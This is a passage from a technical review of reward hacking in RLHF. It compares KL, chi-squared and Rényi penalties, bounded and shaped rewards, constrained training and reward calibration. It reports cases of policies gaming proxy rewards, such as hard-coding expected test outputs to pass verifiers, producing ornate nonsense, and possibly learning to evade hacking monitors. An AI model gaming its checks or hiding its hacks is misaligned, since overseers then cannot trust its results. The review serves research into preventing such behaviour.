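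The researchers tested two reward models for heavy-tailed scores: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on text from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats.

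These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but samples of 16,000 or 30,000 texts can't rule out an error with a probability of 10^−12. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Kwa and colleagues think the true reward probably fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because errors depend on response quality. Light tails don't explain the fall. In one of their examples, V is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses, so strong selection can't keep raising true utility. If the largest errors occur on bad responses, true utility can fall.

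### Penalizing large probability ratios

KL divergence did not reveal the problem in the example because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the new policy's responses. The ratio for the errors was a billion, but its logarithm was only about 21, and only one response in a thousand was an error. Several alternatives restrict the ratio more directly.

Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, draw at random from the top fraction of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by the proxy. If the fraction is 1%, no response can become more than 100 times as likely as before. The errors in the example would then have a probability of at most 10^−10 and add only about 0.0001 to the expected reward. Multiplying the rewards by four has no effect, because only the ranking matters. (Best-of-n has a similar limit, since drawing n responses can't make any of them more than n times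 as likely.)

The cap on the ratio also limits good responses. A brilliant answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts can become no more frequent than once in 10,000. The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is. If that policy behaves dangerously once in 1,000 attempts, the quantilizer could do so once in ten.

The chi-squared divergence averages π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 over the new policy's responses, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. For the change in the example, the chi-squared divergence is about one million and the KL divergence is 0.02. If all other responses score 0, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient 1 puts almost all its probability on the errors, while under a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient it gives them a probability of about 5 × 10^−7.

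Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this divergence. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let each σ be a standard deviation under that policy. Then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the policy must have improved on the reference. The bound suggests subtracting σ_proxy √(1 − ρ²) × √χ² from the proxy reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the weight on √χ² is 0.6 times the proxy's standard deviation. Quadrupling the rewards quadruples the weight, so the formula accounts for reward scale explicitly. However, estimating ρ requires a sample of true rewards.

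*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that over-optimization when training on a fixed set of comparisons is partly a fault of the algorithm, because KL-regularized methods rely on reward estimates even where the data provide little information. The guarantee for the paper's chi-squared method depends on how well the data cover the good policy it is compared with, while known guarantees for the usual methods require good coverage of every policy that training might consider.

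In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. They raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the transformed scores. With a power of 8, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. The ranking stays the same, so the proxy's accuracy on pairs does too.

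With a KL penalty and powers of 6 or more, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. But all the runs used a penalty coefficient of 1, and higher-order Rényi penalties are stricter at the same coefficient. The power transformation also made large scores much larger, as well as making the tail heavier, so a larger KL coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse.

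Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy to find nonsense token sequences that a reward model scores highly. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. This tail came from the reward model's own flaws, but the setup was artificial because the reward model received the response without the prompt.

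### Improving the reward model

A larger reward model, more comparisons, or fresh human feedback on the responses the policy has started to give can correct the proxy, which none of these penalties does. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of fresh feedback by assuming that a and b stay the same in each round and that distances add across rounds. Under these assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b d log k to the final true reward.

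Under this formula, four rounds would quadruple both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. They expect it to fail when k is large. It also seems far more optimistic than the logarithmic rule of Aouad and colleagues, but that rule assumes that developers choose all the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. Fresh feedback is valuable because it targets the responses that currently exploit the proxy.

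### What closeness to the reference policy protects

A KL limit provides some protection. If an outcome has probability q under the reference policy, a policy within K nats of the reference can give it a probability of at most (K + 0.69) / log(1/q). For an outcome with probability 10^−12, a limit of 0.1 nats allows at most about 3%, but a limit of 10 nats allows about 39%. A limit of 10 nats also allows a policy to always produce an outcome that occurs once in 22,000 episodes under the reference policy.

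The KL budget has to cover the whole episode because KL divergence adds up over steps. An agent that takes 10,000 steps at 0.001 nats each uses 10 nats in total, even though every step looks almost unchanged.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how a policy can use such a budget. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The open model Mixtral served as the reference policy and played the student. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, because the reward either overwhelmed it or was too weak for the model to learn. They therefore capped the KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

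An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then did the same. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation had become silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty responses were at least as frequent, although the KL divergence per token was lower.

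Cohen and colleagues conclude that a policy can stay close to a reference policy trained on human text while behaving in ways no person would. The reference policy only imitates people, and a careful imitator gives some probability to actions people would never take, because it can't rule them out. They prove that after a simple but unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy that doesn't depend on episode length. More training data increases this divergence only extremely slowly.

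The proof concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run. The experiment involved only a few training runs, but it supports the part of the argument about simple behavior. The proposed remedy is a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it, and asks for help when those models disagree, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

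Laidlaw and colleagues raise a different objection, that small changes in each action can eventually lead to very different situations. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favored saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They therefore propose penalizing changes in occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

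The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Each method uses its best penalty coefficient, which developers could not identify without knowing the true reward.

| | RLHF | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
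| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | – | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | – | −1.15 | −47.6 |

In RLHF, either penalty prevented the severe hacking that occurred without one, and the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs. In glucose control, penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Closeness in actions and closeness in occupancy are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, so the RLHF column has no separate occupancy results. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, so a developer who checks only how much each action has changed could miss a large change in the outcome.

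## Do bounded rewards reduce hacking in training?

A bound limits how much a policy can gain from any single error in its proxy reward, including the rare, extreme errors that a KL penalty may fail to stop. Reward shaping, which transforms the reward model's scores without retraining it, can impose a bound in several ways. The simplest is to cap the reward at a fixed value. Another is to use a smooth curve that flattens gradually, so each extra point of raw reward counts for less than the one before.

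### Rewarding the probability of a good response

The log-sigmoid transformation, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from the outcome that training should produce. Suppose a developer could sample from the reference policy and keep only the responses that people would call good. The result would be a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) × p(good | y). The tilted policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(u(y)/β). With β = 1, the two distributions match if

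u(y) = log p(good | y)

A Bradley-Terry score can't give the probability by itself, because it has no natural zero. Wang and colleagues therefore define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry formula then supplies the probability, and the reward for training becomes

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference response's score. Both scores contain the same arbitrary constant for the prompt, so the subtraction removes it.

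This reward is the log of a probability, so it can't rise above 0. A response that ties with the reference gets log 0.5, or about −0.69, so even a perfect hack can score only 0.69 higher. The reward has no lower limit, since the log falls indefinitely as the probability approaches 0. Far below the reference, the transformed reward is almost equal to r − r_ref, so differences between bad responses stay nearly the same size. Training therefore rewards improving a bad response more than improving a good one by the same amount.

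Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. The responses' raw scores differ by about 2.3. With β = 1 and raw rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 10. With transformed rewards, it multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model trained on noisy human choices probably can't reliably tell such responses apart, and people would hardly notice the difference if the reference is already good.

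Like any cap, this one protects little when β is small. The largest possible advantage over a response that ties with the reference grows from a factor of 2 at β = 1 to about a million at β = 0.05.

### Choosing the reference and combining rewards

The reference score determines where the curve flattens. If it is too low, the reward saturates while the responses still need improvement. If it is too high, nearly all responses fall on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation does little more than subtract a constant. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and trained a model to predict the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they based the reference score on variations of "I can't answer that", since a refusal is already harmless enough.

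The lack of a lower bound is useful when developers combine rewards. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it is both helpful and harmless is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores have almost the same total. With transformed rewards and β = 1, the balanced response gains odds of about 1.8 to 1 over the other, because a very high score on one property can't compensate for failure on the other.

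### Results with the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. For each reward, they trained policies with a range of KL coefficients, which let them compare win rates at equal distances from the starting model.

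The transformation also shrinks the reward scale, so a comparison at a single β would have mixed the effect of the curve with the effect of a higher effective temperature. For helpfulness, β ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw rewards and from 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed ones. At equal KL divergence, the transformed reward gave higher win rates throughout the tested range, according to both judges.

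The transformation also substantially reduced two shortcuts that policies learned from raw scores. Training on raw helpfulness scores made the model format more answers as lists, and training on raw harmlessness scores taught it to send users to a therapist, doctor or lawyer. At similar KL divergence, policies trained with the transformation produced fewer responses with very high or very low proxy scores.

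Neither part of the transformation improved performance on its own. Subtracting the reference score left performance unchanged, as the theory predicts for a constant shift. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made performance worse, because the same raw score can mean different things on different prompts.

When the researchers trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the sum of transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. It also did better in best-of-n with up to 191 samples and in lightly trained policies. Reward hacking is limited in those cases, so the gain there probably came from a better balance between the two goals. The gap widened in policies far from the starting model, as the raw rewards led to hacking.

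### Preference As Reward

The log-sigmoid rewards the logarithm of a winning probability. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose rewarding the probability itself. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M responses from the starting model and computes

reward = average of σ(r − r_ref) over the M reference responses

The result is the reward model's estimate of how often the new response would beat one from the starting model. The default is ten reference responses per prompt, though one worked about as well. PAR has a floor of 0 as well as a ceiling of 1, so it differs from the log-sigmoid most for bad responses:

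| Score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid reward | PAR reward |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6.00 | 0.002 |
| −3 | −3.05 | 0.047 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.953 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

Fu and colleagues base PAR on two design principles, the first of which is that the reward should be bounded. In tests of this principle, lowering a fixed ceiling on raw rewards reduced hacking, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

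The second principle is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, which is where training begins if the model starts out equal to the reference. Sigmoid-like curves worked better when the researchers subtracted the reference score first. A curve that started flat, then rose and leveled off abruptly, gave lower win rates early in training and led to hacking later.

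### Similar peaks, different endings

The main comparison used the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 training examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model started from the same base model and ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. Fu and colleagues trained each policy with PPO for one pass through the data and saved ten checkpoints. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained policies' responses with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length.

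| Reward used in training | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Mean-and-deviation scaling | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clipping around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of the epoch, untreated training had ruined the model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, it produced ornate nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. The hacking was subtler in a second set of runs, which used Anthropic's helpfulness data. When asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, the untreated model praised Caribbean beaches and hotels at length without comparing prices.

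Yet the untreated run had passed through a checkpoint as good as PAR's. The best checkpoints of all six methods scored between 69.0% and 72.2%, and small differences in this range mean little. PAR's final checkpoint scored higher than its "best" one because the researchers had picked the best checkpoints on a different set of prompts. PAR kept the model good for longer, giving developers more time to stop training, but it didn't make the best model better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that hacking would appear with PAR too if training continued long enough.

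The PAR paper's abstract says that PAR's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than competing approaches, but in the results its lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points with the adjustment for length and 4.4 points without it. The more important difference appeared in a second epoch, when min-max scaling deteriorated and PAR did not.

The researchers also plotted the reward model's predicted win rate against the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3. For the shaped rewards, the two agreed at first, but the judged win rate fell sharply once the predicted win rate passed about 80%. PAR limited the decline by keeping the predicted win rate lower. The plot supports stopping training before the predicted win rate gets too high, but 80% may not be the right limit for another reward model.

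### Is it the bound or the scale?

Clipping failed in this comparison even though it imposes a bound. Its limits were one running standard deviation above and below the running mean, so the ceiling rose whenever the policy learned to earn higher scores. The ceilings in the tests of the first principle were fixed, and they helped.

Min-max scaling is linear. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range so far, so every gap between scores shrinks by the same factor. Mean-and-deviation scaling is also linear, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the range. If the highest and lowest scores are six standard deviations apart, min-max rewards vary only a sixth as much as mean-and-deviation rewards. One method finished at 67.0% and the other at 0.03%. Both are linear, so the shape of the curve can't explain this difference, but reward scale could.

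PAR also changes the reward's scale. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a small score difference near the reference counts at most a quarter as much as it does in training on raw rewards. Three points above the reference, the slope is about 0.045. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 used in all the main runs, this is locally like training on raw rewards with a coefficient of 0.11. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 also reduced hacking with raw rewards, so part of PAR's benefit may come from a higher effective temperature. A comparison at equal KL divergence, like the one for the log-sigmoid, would help separate the effect of bounding the reward from the effect of rescaling it.

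The KL coefficient was 4 to 28 times lower than those Wang and colleagues used for transformed helpfulness rewards, which may also explain why the log-sigmoid did badly by the end. The log-sigmoid's slope below the reference is also up to four times PAR's maximum slope.

At this coefficient, PAR's bound barely constrains the optimal policy. That policy does at least as well on the training objective as the reference policy, so its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in reward. If the reward lies between 0 and B, the KL divergence is therefore at most B/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of this order and uses it to justify capping rewards. For PAR, with B = 1 and β = 0.005, the limit is 200 nats, whereas picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a divergence of only about 10 nats. So the protection in these experiments must come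 mainly from how training proceeds, with weak incentives at high scores slowing the drift toward bad responses.

Fu and colleagues emphasize that large rewards made the errors of PPO's value network large and unstable, which can lead to overly aggressive policy updates. They support this with a theorem that limits the variance of bounded returns, but the limit is 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. Their runs used γ = 1, which makes the limit infinite.

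A second theorem shows that among rewards whose average equals the winning probability, such as a coin flip with that probability, the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy gradient. The theorem doesn't apply to a raw score or a score with a ceiling, because their averages are different.

Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained the same model on the same data with GRPO, which has no value network, even with untreated rewards. Win rates fell slightly late in training, but the proxy reward fell with them. PAR did only slightly better than untreated rewards, and linear rescaling made no difference because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which cancels it. The missing value network could explain the lack of hacking, but so could this normalization, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

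### Clipping tests on a 7-billion-parameter model

Before PAR, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed reward limits on Vicuna-7B, clipping rewards to between −c and c before subtracting the KL penalty. The researchers focused on one common form of hacking, in which responses grow longer without getting better. Their judge, GPT-4, also tends to favor long answers, so they compared the best scores each setting achieved at the same average length.

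A well-chosen reward limit improved PPO's results at response lengths close to the starting model's, and clipping could also improve ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value network. A tight limit of c = 1 could hinder learning by removing the incentive to find better responses. With clipping on, changing the KL coefficient had little effect at these lengths, and the best value for PPO's own clipping parameter became harder to find. The paper concludes that reward clipping needs careful tuning.

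Its preferred solution is instead to change the reward model so that it gives one score for quality and another that tracks length, then train the policy on only the quality score. This cut the correlation between reward and length almost to zero, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The resulting policies beat those trained with ordinary reward models, even when the latter used clipping and length penalties and had a larger search over settings.

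That success did not carry over to Fu and colleagues' comparison, where the same kind of reward model led to a final win rate of 0% and the longest responses of any method. Removing one known error left the policy free to exploit others, and in that setup it apparently didn't even keep responses short.

### Stopping at a target reward

A ceiling limits the reward of each response. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the policy's average reward. The method looks for the "proxy point", the average proxy reward beyond which true performance starts to fall, and trains the policy to reach that point and stay there.

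Their tests used GPT-2 on everyday dialogue. One proxy reward measured overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality and diversity measures stood in for true performance. As either proxy rose, this average first rose and then fell. The best stopping point for each proxy depended on the other, so choosing targets jointly worked better than choosing them separately.

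The most successful version minimizes the KL divergence from the starting model while requiring each average reward to equal its target. Training increases a reward's weight when the reward's average is below its target. The weight can become negative when the average is above the target, which pushes the reward back down. In principle, this removes the problem of reward scale, because multiplying a reward and its target by four leaves the set of acceptable policies unchanged.

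This version outperformed ordinary PPO and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. The targets had to be fairly accurate, because performance leveled off early when they were 10% too low, and over-optimization occurred when they were 10% too high. Finding the targets also requires some measurements of true performance. The first method needed ten training runs, while a later version searched during a single, longer run but still had to measure true performance repeatedly.

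*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained PPO on Alpaca-7B. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward, and the proxy reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward close to its target, but the true reward kept changing. Very different responses can produce the same average proxy reward, so their quality can change while the average stays steady.

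Dai and colleagues attribute reward hacking to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the true reward on about 76% of comparisons when responses used only tokens that were plausible under that data, but on only 58% when they contained other tokens. Their method gives implausible tokens the lowest possible value and leaves other values unchanged, and it achieved the highest true reward in these tests. Limiting the score can't separate familiar responses from unfamiliar ones, because both may score the same.

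Some supporting evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, although the rewards steered generation without changing the model's weights. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that strong, uncapped steering raised the proxy reward, while the share of responses GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this hacking at every strength they tried.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

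Bounding rewards is not enough to prevent hacking, since models can also hack rewards from verifiers, which are usually just 0 or 1. In *Tmax*, the terminal-agent recipe discussed earlier, the team suspected that weak verifiers had let the model take shortcuts. Fu and colleagues point to work from 2025 in which language models reached correct answers to mathematics problems through unsound reasoning. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), observes that hacking has spread from final outputs to the reasoning process.

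A bound reduces the extra reward that a hack can earn over an honest response. With a pass-or-fail verifier, that extra reward is already zero, but hacks can still outnumber honest solutions because they are easier to find. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and passes by hard-coding the expected test outputs once in 100. Every pass earns the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps the hack ten times as common as the honest solution. As β approaches zero, about 91% of its attempts are hacks. If the model had solved the task honestly in 20% of attempts, that share would be about 5%.

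Reward shaping can't change these proportions, because any increasing transformation of a two-valued reward only shifts and rescales it. With a reference score of 0, PAR would turn 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73. The optimal policy would be the same as with the original rewards and a β about 4.3 times as large. This higher effective temperature would make all passing responses less common, honest or not. If GRPO then divided by the group's standard deviation, this effect would disappear.

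To favor honest solutions, the reward has to distinguish them from hacks. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a reward designed to do this using a monitor that scores each token for signs of hacking. Passing the tests normally earns 4 points. A response loses this bonus if at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7, and each token that scores above 0.5 gets a penalty of 4. The reward is still bounded, but a detected hack earns less than an honest pass.

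The monitor has to be accurate. When the researchers tried an alternative monitor that also flagged ordinary text, the reward fell to zero and they stopped the run at step 90. A policy might also learn to avoid detection rather than not to hack. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that every added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit.

A cap is more useful when training adds a second reward to the verifier's. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus for varied solutions, caps it at a fixed maximum, and gives it only to correct responses. The cap limits how far variety can outweigh correctness, and restricting the bonus this way removes the incentive to give wrong but unusual answers. Neither measure helps if the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

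### What saturation costs

Flattening high rewards removes real differences in quality along with errors. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the 99.9% response might be an excellent answer and the 99% response a good one. This loss matters most when the reference is weak. If the starting model writes poor code, a working program and an elegant, well-tested one may both beat its attempts almost every time and so receive nearly equal rewards, even if people clearly preferred the second.

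As training succeeds, PAR gives good and excellent answers increasingly similar rewards, because its reference responses always come from the starting model. Developers could restore the difference by drawing new reference responses from the improved policy, but this would also restore the incentive to pursue higher scores, where the reward model may be less reliable. Whether the change helps or does harm depends on whether the reward model can still score those answers accurately.

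Some saturation is desirable. When several good responses have nearly equal rewards, the optimal policy roughly preserves their original proportions, so small scoring differences no longer eliminate variety. Wang, Lin and colleagues also prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and B, and the developer knows each response's true value, the reward that gives the highest average value is a step function. It assigns B to every response above a prompt-specific threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value that the optimized policy achieves. So under a fixed bound, ignoring differences between good responses can be the best choice, because it leaves the full reward range for separating good responses from bad. With an imperfect reward model, a sharp step would turn small errors near the threshold into large errors in the reward, and the method they use in practice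 replaces it with a sigmoid.

Normalizing a bounded reward can undo its saturation. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. PAR turns these scores into 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, which are almost equal. GRPO's group normalization then turns them into advantages of about −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. These differences are as large as in any other group, although the lowest score stands out more than it did before PAR. With GRPO, a bounded reward therefore loses much of its ability to weaken updates from groups of high-scoring responses.

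## Does calibrating the reward reduce hacking?

PAR and the log-sigmoid both turn a reward into an estimated chance of winning, so they depend on how accurate those estimates are. In the PAR experiments, judged win rates fell once predicted win rates passed about 80%. Calibration usually means making such estimates match actual win rates, but papers on reward hacking use the word in three senses.

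Probability calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the responses that a reward model rates as 70% likely to be good should be good. Rank calibration replaces each score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Weight calibration combines several rewards or models and fits their weights to a trusted measure, such as known correct answers.

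The clearest reduction in hacking during training comes from a method related to rank calibration, which compares each response with what the reference policy would have written. The most direct test of better probability calibration is inconclusive. Weight calibration has worked in small tests, but only for choosing between finished answers.

### Measuring probability calibration

Researchers usually measure probability calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compute

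ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Suppose 60% of predictions average 0.9 but come true 80% of the time, while the rest average 0.6 and come true 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. For predictions about which of two responses people prefer, *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every comparison in both orders when calculating the error.

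A low ECE doesn't make a reward useful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that always predicting the average success rate gives an ECE of zero, so the paper also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If half of all responses are good, always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25, while perfect predictions score 0.

Some reward models start out badly calibrated. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied a sigmoid to the raw scores of a Bradley-Terry model, a widely used type, it predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. This is partly expected because these scores have no natural zero. Training can greatly improve calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 5.2% on a standard benchmark, compared with 26.7% for the baseline model, while accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. But the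 benchmark's responses are fixed, so it doesn't test calibration on responses from a policy optimized against the reward model.

The simplest correction for a Bradley-Terry model multiplies every score by a positive constant. If the model predicts a preference with 90% probability but people agree only 70% of the time, the score gap should shrink from 2.20 to 0.85. At the same β, this makes the effective temperature 2.6 times as high. The scores stay in the same order, so the correction can't fix a wrong ranking.

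### Why calibration can fail under optimization

In theory, perfect calibration would protect strongly against reward hacking. Suppose the reward is the predicted probability that a response is good, and this prediction is calibrated for every prompt and at every score. The tilted policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on the score, so the share of good responses at each score doesn't change. For example, 90% of the responses that score 0.9 are good both before and after training. The optimal policy's average reward would therefore equal its true success rate.

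Measured calibration is much weaker than this, because the ECE averages over ordinary responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad but scores 0.99, while all the others score 0.5 and half of them are good. The ECE is only about 0.0001, but with β = 0.05 the optimal policy gives the bad response 64% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case with three outputs. The reward correlates with true acceptability under the original model, but the output with the highest reward has a probability of 2% and gets that reward mainly because of a spurious feature.

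Errors on different kinds of prompts can also cancel in the average, and a correction that improves calibration on one kind may worsen it on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction for a language model judge on mathematics and applied it to four other subjects. The judge's calibration got worse on all four, and its ECE on instruction following rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

Another difficulty is that real training doesn't follow the tilted policy exactly, so the mix of responses at a given score can change as the policy does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to this drift, since the reward model learned from the earlier policy's outputs. It argues that standard RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited training data. Its method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the current policy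 without collecting new data. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software agents, shows that the gap between predicted and actual success at each score multiplies the policy gradient, so calibration errors directly distort the updates.

If optimization favors the highest scores, those are the scores to check. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, do this for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The average true reward after best-of-n is then

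V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

With n = 64, 47% of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of ranks. Gui and colleagues therefore compare the average true reward in the top ranks with the overall average. If the top-rank average is lower, the responses the reward model scores highest are worse on average than random ones.

The test covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the top eighth of responses by reward was worse than average. In one case, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with the reward model Starling-7B lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The new measure predicted very well where a lower n would help (AUC 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference within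 the margin of error, so focusing on the top ranks, though right in theory, showed no clear advantage here.

### A direct test of better probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. Each judge estimated the probability that a mathematics answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. One used the model's ordinary next-token probabilities, and the other used an output layer that the researchers' company, FuturixAI, had trained to make decisions. The researchers corrected both judges with the same two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from other models. They then used each judge's probabilities as rewards to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps.

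| Reward | ECE during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The decision judge had half the calibration error of the ordinary judge, and the policy trained with it did as well as one trained on the answer key. That policy scored 1.3 points higher than the ordinary judge's policy, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.5 to 3.1) includes zero. The decision judge also ranked answers slightly better, so even a clear lead could have come from ranking rather than calibration.

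The bigger problem for the question of hacking is that neither policy clearly hacked its reward. Throughout training, both judges gave average rewards below the policy's true accuracy, and the ordinary judge's gap was about twice as large. Underrating answers doesn't lead to hacking, and GRPO removes any underrating that is the same for every answer in a group when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Testing whether calibration prevents hacking would require a longer run or a weaker judge, so that the policy hacks the worse-calibrated reward.

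The decision judge became overconfident on problems that the original model mostly failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained on these problems scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key, which is within the margin of error. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy apparently wasn't learning to exploit the overconfidence.

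*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports substantially less over-optimization with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The model also breaks rewards into sparse factors to suppress biases such as a preference for longer responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

### Turning scores into ranks

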